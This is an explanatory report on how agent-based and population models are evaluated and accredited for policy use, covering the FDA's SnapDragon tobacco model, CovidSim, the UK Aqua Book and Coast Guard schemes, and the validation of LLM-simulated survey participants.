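The committee found no existing framework for evaluating agent-based models in tobacco control, so it wrote one. Evaluators first describe the model, including its purpose, agents, underlying theories and data sources. They then follow the project from its resources to its effects on policy. The committee expected most evaluations to cover five categories, each with its own questions. It had enough information to assess only two for SnapDragon, because the model was still in development.

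| Category | Example of a question | Outcome for SnapDragon |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Were funders and future users available while the team designed the model? | Not assessed |
| Technical best practices | How did the team measure uncertainty? | Few data, and no test of predictions |
| Model suitability | Does the model capture the main processes in the real world? | Several assumptions conflict with research on smoking |
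| Communication and translation | Could others reproduce the results? | Too early to assess |
| Policy outcomes | Did the model inform a decision? | Too early to assess |

The Institute of Medicine committee wanted evaluators to use the framework as a guide rather than a checklist, plan the evaluation early, include outside experts, and examine the model's concept. It quoted the National Research Council's 2007 review, which shaped the EPA's guidance, on the common fault that peer review panels tend to accept a model's key assumptions and examine only its construction and use. For a social simulation, such a review would miss most of the problem, which lies in the assumptions.

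The framework lacks the levels in NASA's standard and the model risk rating in the ASME standard, so a team cannot use it to determine how much evidence would be enough. The committee nevertheless considered the model's intended use. SnapDragon divides people into users and non-users, but former smokers suffer much of the disease that tobacco causes. The committee considered this a limitation if the FDA used the model by itself, but not if the FDA used it only to supply rates to a population model that tracks former smokers.

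### The verdict on the concept

The committee's main criticism was that using tobacco never changes an agent's opinion of it in the model. Between a third and a half of American adolescents had tried a cigarette, and many never became regular smokers, probably often because they disliked the experience. Teenagers whose first cigarettes are menthol are more likely to become regular smokers than those who start with ordinary ones. Smokers quit at higher rates after 50, when the health effects begin to show. In all three cases, the product itself seems to influence people independently of social pressure.

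Agents are also not influenced by whether their friends smoke. Two friends who both have an opinion of 0.5 influence Pat identically, even if only one of them smokes. Yet much of the research that Finley and colleagues cited in support of a network model concerns behaviour. It found, for instance, that adolescents were more likely to smoke if their best friend or more than half of their friends did. The omission matters for policy because a tax in SnapDragon raises the thresholds but leaves opinions unchanged. Smokers who quit because of the tax go on spreading the same favourable opinion, so smoking can never become less attractive simply because fewer people do it.

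The committee also found no evidence for the rule that people move towards the average opinion of those around them. Under that rule, some people would meet enough enthusiasts to start smoking at 35 or 50. But among Americans aged 30 to 34 who had smoked, 99.2% had started by the age of 26. The developers could have prevented late starts by raising the initiation threshold with age, but then the age pattern would come from the threshold rather than from the exchange of opinions.

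The model also represented relapse poorly. Under the example thresholds above, a smoker who quits when her opinion falls below 0.4 can start again only after it rises above 0.7. Real people often relapse within weeks because they crave nicotine, even though their opinion of smoking hasn't changed.

A model may leave out a process that has little bearing on the question. SnapDragon's developers could argue that a campaign's effect over a few months depends mainly on what people hear, so slow changes through experience matter little. The committee partly accepted this when it described the model as suitable only for short-term effects, not long-term dynamics. Even for short-term effects, it doubted that the model could produce more than qualitative scenarios, because nobody knew how to measure real people's starting opinions and thresholds.

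### Calibration, validation and fitness for policy

The team had matched the national share of smokers, about 18% at the time, only by tuning the model. An invented example shows how little such a match proves. Suppose that in one model, opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and people smoke if theirs is above 0.82. In another, 18% of people have an opinion of 0.9, everyone else is at 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. Both models match the 18%. Now a campaign lowers every opinion by 0.05, and for simplicity there is no addiction. In the first model, people who started between 0.82 and 0.87 quit, and smoking falls to 13%. In the second, nobody quits. The groundwater models of Oreskes and colleagues have the same problem, because they give the same values at every well but different results for the leak.

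The committee therefore warned that SnapDragon's flexibility could be a weakness, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. The developers described sensitivity analysis and comparisons with earlier research as verification, but no one had tested whether the model could predict how many people start smoking, quit or smoke at any given time. The committee also found no case in any field where researchers had checked the path an opinion model of this type takes to its final state. The path is important for tobacco policy because regulators compare costs now with health benefits that may take decades to appear.

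Finley and colleagues had planned to run the model many times with different parameters and to report outcomes with "explicit reliability bounds". The committee explained that this would not have been enough. Varying the inputs shows how the model reacts to them, but if the model leaves out a relevant process, the range of results may be unrelated to the range of possible outcomes. For example, SnapDragon could have given a narrow range for the effect of a tax while omitting imitation.

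The committee concluded that it was "unlikely that the model will be able to generate credible assessments of policies". The FDA had asked for suggested improvements, but the committee declined to give any because fixing the faults would have meant building a new model. It recommended that the FDA's tobacco centre not pursue SnapDragon "as an aid for regulatory decision making".

The committee reviewed Sandia's model as it stood on 31 July 2014, when it was unfinished. The developers were still collecting data and had postponed realistic inputs to a later stage. This weakens the criticism that the model had not yet been validated. It does less to answer the criticisms of the concept, because more data would not have given agents a memory of their first cigarette. The review came four years after the work began. The committee recommended that in future the centre consult specialists on the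 behaviour in question from the beginning, when the concept is easier to change.

### The case for better agent-based models

The Institute of Medicine committee saw agent-based modelling as potentially essential for assessing tobacco policies, which can backfire when people respond in unexpected ways. Most tobacco models take starting and quitting rates as inputs and apply them to large groups, so they cannot explain why a new policy would change those rates. Starting, quitting and relapsing all have a strong social component, and agent-based models can represent differences between people and how they influence each other.

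As an example of good practice, the committee described a model of whether American consumers would buy plug-in hybrid cars. Eppstein and colleagues first built it in 2011 with many assumed values. They then surveyed consumers and based one agent on each respondent, which showed that several of their assumptions had been wrong. Higher petrol prices could help persuade people to buy the cars in the first version, but had only a small effect in the version based on the survey. The committee also praised an Australian model of young people's drug use, for which anthropologists and epidemiologists did fieldwork while the modellers revised the code. It had not formally reviewed either model. The change in the car model's results shows that a policy conclusion can depend on values that modellers have guessed, but the better data do not establish that the second version predicts sales correctly.

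It therefore recommended that the FDA's tobacco centre help develop data on how people influence each other, since such data are not commonly collected. The centre should also employ or have access to people who can judge models, and build simple and detailed models side by side. It should compare several kinds of model on the same question and consider their uncertainty when weighing a policy.

In April 2015, a month after the committee's report, a physics journal published *An opinion-driven behavioral dynamics model for addictive behaviors*, a paper on the approach by researchers from Sandia and the FDA's tobacco centre. SnapDragon seems to have played no part in the agency's later rule-making. Sandia continued to model smoking, and *Simulating Smoking Behaviors Based on Cognition-Determined, Opinion-Based System Dynamics* (Naugle, Miner and colleagues, 2015) added beliefs and intentions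 to explain why opinions change. A decade later, the University of Amsterdam's *New model shows how addiction spreads and how people break free* (2025) described a model in which a drive for reward competes with self-control. Both can shift with a person's experiences, and other people influence the outcome. The model adds the missing effect of experience, which makes it more plausible, but it still needs testing against data.

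### Population models in tobacco applications

Forecasts of deaths and disease usually come from population models. These divide people by age, sex and smoking history, and each year move a fixed share of each group from never-smoker to smoker, from smoker to former smoker, and sometimes back. Sandia National Laboratories also built a population model for the FDA, and presented it to the same advisory committee in *Dynamic Population Health Modeling for Multi-Product Tobacco Environment* (2014).

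Manufacturers use similar models when they apply to the FDA. They need permission under section 910 of the federal food and drug law to sell a new tobacco product, and separate permission under section 911 to market it as less harmful. For both, the FDA considers the effect on the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. CORESTA (2025), a cooperation centre for tobacco research, set out these requirements at a workshop on computational models. A typical analysis compares a base case, in which the product does not exist, with a case in which people can switch to it.

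The result depends heavily on a few behavioural inputs. Suppose a new product carries 20% of the excess risk of smoking. If 100 smokers switch completely, the total risk falls by the equivalent of 80 smokers. If 400 people who would never have used tobacco take up the product, they add 400 × 0.2 = 80, and the benefit disappears. The calculation is easy to check, but until the product is on sale, nobody can observe how many smokers will switch or how many non-users will take it up. Companies have to estimate these numbers from trials, surveys of intentions or sales abroad.

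Philip Morris submitted a population model for IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. The model projected fewer deaths if IQOS were on the American market, but in January 2018 the FDA's tobacco advisers voted that the company had not shown that switching reduces the risk of disease. The FDA allowed the sale of IQOS in 2019. In 2020 it let the company claim that switching completely from cigarettes to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces disease. The permitted claim rested mainly on laboratory measurements and studies of people who had switched, so the model probably had little influence on it. The FDA also required the company to monitor who uses IQOS, including young people, which could show whether the model's assumptions about behaviour were right.

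In 2018 the agency was considering its own proposal to limit nicotine to a level that would make cigarettes barely addictive, and for this it relied more on a population model. FDA researchers asked outside experts how many smokers would quit or switch and how many fewer people would start, then entered the answers into the model. They projected that by 2100 the limit would prevent more than 33 million people from becoming regular smokers. The behavioural response, which SnapDragon was meant to generate, came from the experts' judgement. Critics can see this main assumption and dispute it directly, but nobody could check the experts' figures against a real case because no country had imposed such a limit.

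### Faults of SnapDragon and faults of the field

Some of SnapDragon's weaknesses were design choices that another team could have avoided with what was known in 2010. Others would be a problem for anyone who simulates social influence, including the influence of AI systems.

| Weakness | Where it comes from | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking does not change opinions of smoking | SnapDragon | Feedback from experience to opinion |
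| Agents cannot imitate smoking or quitting | SnapDragon | Influence through visible behaviour |
| No realistic relapse | SnapDragon | A separate state for former smokers |
| Agents without realistic personal characteristics | SnapDragon | Existing national surveys |
| Unsupported averaging rule | Both: the team chose it, but rival rules had little testing either | Experiments that track how opinions change |
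| Influence and choice of friends look alike | Social influence in general | Data on friendships and behaviour over time, or random assignment |
| Different settings fit the same total | Social influence in general | Data on subgroups and on responses to past policies |
| Unknown speed of change | Social influence in general | Repeated measurements of the same people |

A model of AI influence could easily repeat the same design faults. Its builders might let a chatbot change what agents think but leave out what agents do as a result, or how a bad experience with the chatbot affects their trust in it. Specialists in persuasion or political behaviour would probably notice such gaps if the team consulted them before writing the code.

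Solving the general problems requires new data. Randomly assigning who talks to the chatbot separates influence from choice of friends, at least for the chatbot's direct effect. It doesn't show whether volunteers pass a changed view on to people outside the experiment. To learn that, researchers would have to identify the volunteers' friends, ask for their views before and after, and repeat the questions for months. Valente's study came close for smoking, with three years of data on friendships and behaviour, but it measured opinions of tobacco only once.

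## Covid-19 simulations and a proposed accreditation process for agent-based models

Outside experts reviewed the FDA's tobacco model before the agency based any decision on it. In March 2020 the British government had only days to choose a response to Covid-19, and it relied partly on a simulation whose code nobody outside the modelling team could inspect.

### What CovidSim projected

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9, appeared on 16 March 2020. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London produced it with a program now called CovidSim, which they had written to study influenza pandemics. Each simulated person lives in a household and meets others at school, at work and in the wider community. Infected people pass the virus to some of those they meet, and the program counts the resulting hospital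 admissions and deaths.

CovidSim's best-known projection was that if nobody tried to slow the epidemic, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths if hospitals ran out of room. Simple multiplication gives nearly the same British figure. The modellers assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, and CovidSim projected that 81% of the population would catch the virus. With 65 million inhabitants, that makes 65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 474,000 deaths. The projection therefore depended mainly on how contagious and deadly the virus was, and much less on the simulated schools and offices.

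The detail mattered more when the team compared policies. If people with symptoms isolated, their households went into quarantine and everyone over 70 reduced their contacts, deaths would fall by about half, but patients would still need several times more intensive care beds than the country had. The team concluded that only much broader restrictions could keep the epidemic within hospital capacity, and that the government might have to keep reimposing them until a vaccine arrived. These comparisons needed assumptions about behaviour, such as that 70% of households would comply when a member had to isolate, but nobody had measured how the British public would respond to such an order.

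Within days, CNN reported that the American and British governments had changed strategy after the report. On 23 March, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people to stay at home. The government wrote on its page for the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's paper that the modelling had informed policy in the UK and other countries, and called it "the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing". Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) write in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* that the government relied on the model "in part" during March and April. Ministers also had news from Italian hospitals and advice from other modelling groups.

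The model's influence was still high. There were no data on this virus spreading unchecked through Britain, and only partial data from other countries, so the model's influence was at least moderate on NASA's matrix and arguably significant. The consequence of a wrong decision was catastrophic, which puts either rating in a red cell. An error in either direction could do great harm. If CovidSim underestimated the epidemic, people would die for lack of restrictions, and if it overestimated the epidemic, children would lose months of school and many adults their income for too little benefit. An engineer who is unsure about a beam can assume a heavier load to be safe. Ministers had no equivalent, because assuming a worse epidemic increased the risk of needless harm from lockdown.

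### The code, the reproduction and the uncertainty study

On 22 March Ferguson wrote on Twitter that CovidSim consisted of "thousands of lines of undocumented C" and was more than 13 years old. Imperial released a version of the code in late April, after outside software engineers had helped to tidy it. Programmers who read it complained about its structure and lack of tests. Some also found that it could give different results when they ran it twice with the same random seed, which was a real failure of verification. Some critics concluded that the government should disregard the projections. Defenders replied that CovidSim is random by design and that its users average many runs, so a difference between two runs hardly matters. That holds only if the fault shuffles the random numbers without shifting the average, which is hard to tell from reading the code.

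Rerunning the program was a better test. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to regenerate the report's main British tables. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, helped found CODECHECK, a scheme in which independent researchers try to rerun published code. He used the files and issued a certificate in late spring 2020. Most of his figures differed from the published ones by less than 5%. This dispelled the suspicion that the tables were an accident of faulty code, but it could not show that the model resembled the epidemic.

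Edeling and colleagues measured uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs, which they distinguish from uncertainty in the model's structure and in the scenario, meaning the policies and events that the modellers suppose will follow. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, and the researchers found 19 to which its results were most sensitive. The program magnified uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. If that is a factor of three, inputs uncertain by 15% could leave the projected deaths uncertain by 45%, and a reader who saw only a single published number would not know this.

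According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), three parameters caused half of the variation in the results. One was biological, the latency period between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two, the delay before infected people isolate and the effectiveness of social distancing, depend on how people behave. Two of the three most influential inputs were therefore among the hardest for epidemiologists to measure in advance. Governments can influence both through policy, so forecasting them partly means forecasting how well those policies will work.

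Edeling and colleagues also compared the model with observed data and found substantial bias. They concluded that a range obtained by varying the inputs would not have been enough. The Institute of Medicine committee made the same objection to the tobacco model.

### Judging the projections afterwards

The projection of 510,000 deaths cannot be checked against an actual outcome, because Britain did not let the epidemic run its course. The projection also helped to bring about the lockdown that prevented that outcome, so the lower death toll of the first wave is not evidence against it. By the end of 2023, about 230,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates, despite lockdowns and vaccines. That makes a toll in the hundreds of thousands plausible for an epidemic without either, but it cannot confirm the figure of 510,000.

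The scenarios with restrictions are easier to compare with events. In October 2020 researchers at the University of Edinburgh reported in the *BMJ* that CovidSim would have forecast British deaths well if its users had started with a reproduction number of about 3.5 rather than 2.4, the main value in Report 9. The reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects at the start. This result gives some support to the model's structure, but the researchers chose 3.5 after the deaths had occurred, so the match is a result of calibration. The Report 9 team had estimated the number in March from the early outbreak in Wuhan, and the virus seems to have spread faster in Britain.

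*Extract of a report by the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team* (2023) is the part of Report 9 that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry took into evidence. In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that the government had acted too late, and that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure also comes from a model, so even the official verdict depends on a simulated alternative. The Imperial team was probably right that mild measures would overwhelm the hospitals, but its report was a poor guide to how many people would die under each policy. Ministers in March 2020 mainly needed to know whether hospitals would be overwhelmed, whereas a regulator setting a numerical limit needs reliable estimates of quantities such as deaths.

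### Reviews of other pandemic models

CovidSim received far more scrutiny than most agent-based models built during the pandemic. *[In]Credible Models*, a review of policy simulations by Belfrage and colleagues, discusses the others. Shortly after the outbreak, Squazzoni and colleagues warned that insufficiently rigorous and transparent models could mislead officials. Lorig, Johansson and Davidsson systematically reviewed agent-based Covid-19 models in 2021 and found little documentation or validation. Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant criticised how rarely anyone later evaluated the policies that governments had designed with epidemiological models.

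A further review by Belfrage, Lorig and Davidsson covers agent-based models used in policy-making since 2000. It found little transparency, validation or formal communication of results to officials. It also found no mention, in any of the publications, of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it. Some administrations may have checked models without anyone writing about it in a journal, but a check with no public record does not help citizens or opponents who want to know why officials trusted the result. Belfrage worked on both the review and the proposed accreditation process, so a review by an unconnected group would be useful.

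Validation can be weak because modellers are careless, but also because the data they need may be private. Tolk, Lane and colleagues (2021), in *Panel on Ethical Constraints on Validation, Verification, and Application of Simulation*, describe this problem at universities. One university used confidential records of classes and dormitories to build a model of infections on its campus, which guided its decisions. It could not share the most useful form of the model with poorer universities. A team therefore built an open version, The Artificial University, from class schedules and other public data. Any university could use it, but the validation was weaker for each one because the public data did not describe its own students. The team knew that the universities with the least time and money to replace the built-in data were the most likely to rely on them. Developers of AI systems hold most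 of the data on how people use those systems, so outside modellers of AI influence could face the same choice between a better-validated model and one they can share.

### Proportionate checks in the Aqua Book

When the pandemic began, the British government already had guidance on checking its models, HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015). Edmonds explains in a review, also titled *The Aqua Book*, that the guidance grew out of a failed rail contract. In 2012 the government invited bids to run trains on the InterCity West Coast line, and civil servants modelled them. A legal challenge revealed mistakes in the modelling, and the government had to withdraw its decision and start again. Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, then led a review that catalogued hundreds of government models. A committee turned the recommendations from Macpherson's review into the guidance.

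The book's central principle is proportionality, meaning that the effort spent checking a model should match the risks and how much the department uses it. For example, a colleague might check the formulas in a spreadsheet used once to plan a team's training, while a model used to decide a rail contract worth billions would need independent reviewers and tests throughout its development. The team also keeps a log of checks, versions, the reasons for each change and the risks that came up. The Treasury sums up good analysis in the acronym RIGOUR. The work should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality and objective, with its uncertainty understood and managed and its results robust.

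Four roles keep responsibility clear. A senior responsible officer is accountable for the analysis, a commissioner specifies it, an analyst carries it out, and an analytical assurer checks the quality control. One person may hold several roles.

Proportionality is hard to apply in an emergency. In March 2020 the stakes called for the heaviest checks, but the deadline left time for only the lightest. However, the team had written the program more than a decade earlier, and influenza pandemics were already a known danger. Officials could have had the code documented, tested and reviewed before the emergency, leaving only the new assumptions about Covid-19 to check in March. An agency that expects to need a simulation of AI influence at short notice could likewise have its code checked in advance.

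Edmonds, who researches social simulation at Manchester Metropolitan University, recommends most of the book to his colleagues, but he thinks it puts too little responsibility on the officials who use models. At a Royal Society workshop, participants reported that officials often removed the modellers' caveats as results moved up the hierarchy. Some modellers had become reluctant to draw any definite conclusions. He also criticises the government's use of outside reviewers, who often see only an overview of a model. Good practice in social simulation is to give reviewers the code and a complete description, and Edmonds would also publish the code.

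*The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's draft revision dated 11 June 2025, mentions no official edition later than the 2015 one. The draft describes itself as preliminary and warns that it may still change substantially.

### The US Coast Guard's accreditation steps

The Aqua Book asks officials to build checking into their ordinary work, while military organisations add accreditation as a separate step. The U.S. Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5200.40*, an instruction that Belfrage and colleagues date to 2006, adapts the practice of the US Department of Defense. It requires staff to justify their confidence in a model before using it for a decision that involves large sums, danger to life or the loss of critical capabilities. The model must have accurate and well-documented assumptions and produce stable, repeatable results, and staff must clearly understand how its behaviour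 relates to the real world. CovidSim would have failed the documentation requirement in March 2020.

Formal accreditation is compulsory only for some uses. They include models that are a primary input to a decision affecting safety, models behind budget requests to outside bodies, and models that the Coast Guard releases to certain other agencies. The senior manager responsible for the decision acts as the Accreditation Authority and has seven duties:

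1. decide whether the model is appropriate for the use, and accredit it formally if the rules require this;
2. write down the intended use;
3. set the acceptability criteria, which are the standards the model must meet;
4. appoint an accreditation agent;
5. approve the agent's accreditation plan, which lists the necessary tests and reviews;
6. record the final decision in writing;
7. if the model stays in service, define how much it may change before it needs a new accreditation.

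Others do the work between these steps. A programme manager appoints the developer and a verification and validation agent, who writes a test plan, carries it out and reports the results. The accreditation agent tells the testers which evidence the decision requires, assesses that evidence and reports to the Accreditation Authority. The authority can accredit the model with limits. Suppose the Coast Guard accredits a rescue boat simulation for choosing stations on one stretch of coast in summer. Using it for winter storms may be a new application, which would need a new decision. Rewriting the code that simulates waves may exceed the threshold from step 7 and also require a new decision.

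One advantage of this sequence, shared with goals under V&V 40, is that the authority sets the criteria before seeing the test results. But the process lacks independence, because the person who wants to use the model also sets the criteria and makes the decision, and one person may fill several of the roles. A senior manager under pressure to decide could easily accept weak evidence for a model whose answer he likes. The Coast Guard describes verification and validation by people who did not develop the model, but does not require it, partly because it can cost more.

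The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Management* (2013) still lists the instruction among its references. The Department of Defense (2024) has since reissued its own policy on verification, validation and accreditation.

### A scheme for public administrations

Belfrage and colleagues build on the Coast Guard's steps to propose a process that civilian administrations could apply to agent-based models. Policy actors define the problem and make the decision, modellers build and test the model, and an independent accreditation unit judges whether it is credible enough for the purpose. The table compares these roles with those in the older schemes.

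| Task | HM Treasury | U.S. Coast Guard | Belfrage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the decision | Senior responsible officer | Accreditation Authority | Policy actors |
| Commission or manage the model | Commissioner | Programme manager | Policy actors |
| Build and test the model | Analyst | Developer, with a separate agent for verification and validation | Modellers |
| Assess the evidence | Analytical assurer | Accreditation agent | Accreditation unit |

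In the Coast Guard's process, the assessor only advises, and the model's user decides whether to accredit it. Belfrage and colleagues let the accreditation unit accredit the model, in whole or in part, and recommend that its members belong to neither the modelling team nor the policy actors on the project. They compare this to peer review, which normally comes too late because journals often publish a model after officials have used it. The unit must understand simulation, the model's subject and the behaviour of the people it simulates. The policy actors may still reject advice based on the model, and they remain accountable for the outcome.

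The unit first writes an accreditation plan with the tests the model must pass and the criteria for passing. The modellers then write a verification and validation plan that includes at least these tests, and update it throughout the project. This plan has eight components, and modellers who leave one out must explain why it is irrelevant. The examples in the table are invented and concern a model of school closures.

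| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Existing protocols | Follow a published validation protocol and note any departure from it |
| Conceptual validation | Go through the assumptions with an epidemiologist before writing code |
| Verification | Check that an isolating child meets nobody outside the household |
| Robustness analysis | Replace the rule for loneliness with another plausible rule and see whether the conclusion changes |
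| Statistical validation | Compare simulated infections in each age group with recorded ones |
| Validation of the model's dynamics | Check that infections pass between schools and households in a realistic order |
| Expert involvement | Record the experts' names, their answers and the parts they approved |
| Update log | Give the date and reason for every test added or dropped |

The plan makes modellers think about the data and experts they need while they still have time to obtain them. Officials can also show it to a court or journalist who asks why they trusted the model. Without the plan, only the modellers could defend the decision, which would shift responsibility from elected politicians to people who were not elected.

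Belfrage and colleagues illustrate the process with a city deciding whether to close its schools in a pandemic. The modellers propose agents who move between family, school, work and friends. Each agent has a level of "social satisfaction" that falls without company, and a lonely agent may stop following the rules. An epidemiologist, a sociologist and a specialist in agent-based models form the accreditation unit. They ask for a list of all assumptions, tests of uncertainty and robustness, and some proof that the model agrees with the real world, "at least logical, not necessarily numerical". They then accredit the model. In the simulations, closing schools slows the disease somewhat but makes children lonely, and the benefit disappears if lonely children meet more people elsewhere. The policy actors weigh this against other advice and close the schools anyway, planning to reopen them gradually.

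The authors chose a pandemic to show that accreditation is possible even under pressure. But the example is hypothetical, and they leave a trial in a real administration to future work. They also do not estimate how long each step would take, and there would hardly have been time in March 2020 to form a unit, write two plans and test a new model. The example also shows how little evidence a unit might accept. The main finding depends on a rule about loneliness that nobody in the example measures, so a strict unit would have asked for evidence of how often children replace school contacts with others.

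### Evaluation after use

Accreditation ends before the decision takes effect, and Belfrage and colleagues want administrations to learn from what happens next. Because the forecast is recorded before the outcome, a real decision offers a rare chance to test the model on data that nobody used to build it. As in the EPA's post-audits, the evaluators have to judge the policy and the model together. Suppose the city's model predicts 500 hospital admissions if 80% of people with symptoms isolate, and the city later counts 900. Surveys show that only 60% isolated, and when the modellers enter 60%, the model gives 850. The gap of 400 consists of 350 admissions due to lower compliance and 50 that the model cannot explain. The city can separate these two parts only if it measured compliance while the policy was running, so the scheme has officials collect data during implementation.

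The paper's formula for evaluating the policy subtracts the observed outcome from the objective and recommends continuing if the result is at least as large as the objective. As printed, the rule seems to be wrong. If a city aims to prevent 1,000 infections and prevents exactly 1,000, the difference is 0, which is less than 1,000, so the formula would recommend ending or changing a policy that fully succeeded. Comparing the outcome directly with the objective would fix this. A trial in a real administration would probably have exposed the problem.

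Neither comparison shows what would have happened under another policy, for example if a city that closed its schools had kept them open. Belfrage and colleagues accept this but still expect evaluation to give some insight into whether the model's conclusions were accurate. Where feasible, an administration could learn more by introducing a policy in some districts first and using the later districts as a comparison.

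### Using a bad model or rejecting a good one

The scheme is meant to limit two risks, which Belfrage and colleagues treat like the two errors of a statistical test. Their hypothesis is that the model is suitable, so the model builder's risk, rejecting a good model, is a type I error, and the model user's risk, using a bad one, is a type II error.

A stricter accreditation unit approves fewer bad models but also rejects more good ones. Suppose an administration assesses 100 models, of which 20 are good enough for their purpose. A lenient unit that accepts 90% of the good models and 30% of the bad ones approves 18 good models and 24 bad ones. A strict unit that accepts 60% of the good models and 5% of the bad ones approves 12 good models and 4 bad ones. The strict unit therefore approves 20 fewer bad models, but it rejects 8 good ones instead of 2. Only better evidence reduces both errors,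 because it helps the unit tell good models from bad ones. In the proposed scheme, the verification and validation plan mainly protects modellers against unjustified rejection, while independent accreditation and later evaluation protect the user.

People can reject a model for trivial reasons. In *Credible Agent-Based Simulation* (Onggo, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2019), the computer scientist Franziska Klügl recalls a model of insects' reproductive decisions that she built with a biologist. The team analysed the results thoroughly, but because the program updated the insects in random order, the output showed slight random effects that looked odd to the biologist. By Klügl's account, these did not affect the conclusions, yet the biologist never trusted or used the model. People can also trust a model too readily, since a smooth animation can make untested rules look convincing.

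The harm from each error depends on what officials would do without the model. Had an accreditation unit rejected CovidSim in March 2020 because of its undocumented code, ministers would still have had to choose a policy, with less information about hospital capacity. Edmonds notes a related danger in the Aqua Book's emphasis on avoiding mistakes. An official who mainly wants to escape blame may find it safer to use no model, even where a flawed one would have improved the policy. The FDA's tobacco centre was better placed to reject its model because the agency could wait for something better. A unit should therefore compare a model with the best available alternative, which may be another model, an experiment or expert judgement. The harm also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. For example, officials could lift a temporary limit on an AI system if later evidence showed the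 system to be harmless.

### Whether engineering procedures suit social models

*Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) of Social Simulations* (Duong, 2010) examines how military-style procedures apply to models of society. According to Belfrage and colleagues' summary, Duong thinks these procedures do not fit entirely, for three reasons. Military training simulations mostly represent processes people already understand, such as the flight of a shell, while many agent-based models are meant to explore unforeseen events. Military reviewers often ask subject experts whether a model's behaviour looks right, but many experts on a society are unfamiliar with computational social science. Social systems are also so uncertain that a good theory may predict only patterns, not precise values.

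Edmonds makes a similar objection to the Treasury's Aqua Book. Its advice on uncertainty suits models in which modellers can estimate the uncertainty and include all the important factors, as in the accounts of a rail contract. In many social situations, a process outside the model can overwhelm its results. He therefore thinks social simulations can almost never forecast successfully, and should instead be used to explain existing data or discover some of the ways a situation could go wrong. On this view, it still makes sense to check that a model is fit for purpose, but a reviewer who tests it as a forecast is checking it for a purpose it cannot serve.

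Military sponsors have met these difficulties too. NSI's *Social Science Validation and Validity Concepts*, which discusses tools for military information operations, lists immature theory and unobservable phenomena among the obstacles to validating them. Information operations include attempts to influence what people believe, so this is close to the subject of AI influence. Engineering is also less settled than the contrast suggests. In *Verification and validation as applied epistemology*, McNamara, Trucano and Backus review the millions that American nuclear weapons laboratories had invested since 1998 in judging the credibility of their simulations, and conclude: "There is no answer. There's a process--and a lot of politics."

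Belfrage and colleagues agree that social outcomes are hard to predict and that existing procedures seem designed for predictable systems, but reply that accreditation does not have to certify a model as correct. In the school example, the unit compares the model with current knowledge and judges whether it suits its intended use, with its shortcomings stated openly. They add that users fully control a simulation's conditions, so they can run every policy in the same artificial society and rank the results. The ranking holds under the model's assumptions, and the modellers must explain why it might not hold in the real city. They argue that even an imperfect process is better than continuing without one.

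The reply is convincing as a defence of accreditation, since neither Duong's nor Edmonds's objections favour using unchecked models. The claim about rankings is weaker, because a ranking can depend on an uncertain assumption just as a forecast can. Suppose a child has 10 contacts a day at school and 5 elsewhere, and each contact elsewhere is twice as likely to spread the disease because it lasts longer. The total risk is 10 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 20 units. If schools close and the child adds 3 contacts elsewhere, the risk falls to 8 × 2 = 16. If the child adds 7, it rises to 12 × 2 = 24, and closing schools is the worse policy. The model ranks the two policies with certainty in either case, but the order depends on how many contacts children add, which can only be learned by observing them.

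Duong's proposal addresses part of this problem by recommending that modellers build a social simulation on one part of the data and test it on the rest. For instance, a team could withhold the records of a few schools or districts and check whether the model reproduces their contacts. But such a test gives little support for predictions about a first lockdown, when people's behaviour may change altogether.

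An accreditation unit can meet Edmonds's objection by limiting the uses it approves. It could accredit a simulation for finding ways harm might arise, such as lonely children undoing the benefit of closed schools, but not for producing numerical estimates. A regulator could use an accredited simulation to decide which kinds of AI influence to study with volunteers, but would need other evidence to set the level at which a limit applies.

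## Validation evidence for populations simulated with language models

Reviewers of a population simulated with a large language model (LLM) have to rely on validation because there are no written rules of behaviour to check. Researchers have compared these simulations with the survey answers of particular individuals, with average effects in experiments, and with collective outcomes such as the spread of news through a network. A simulation of how AI systems influence a whole population would have to get all three right. So far, researchers have tested survey answers most carefully and collective outcomes least carefully.

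### Survey answers of individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built a simulated counterpart for each of 1,052 American adults. An AI program interviewed each participant by voice for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants then answered the widely used General Social Survey (GSS), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers prompted an LLM with the interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later.

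The study became known for finding, in its first version, that the simulated people reproduced the participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). The team has since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and tried other sources of information.

| Basis of the prediction | GSS answers matched |
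|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| LLM with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| LLM with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| LLM with the interview | 69.4% |
| LLM with the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller LLM that also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

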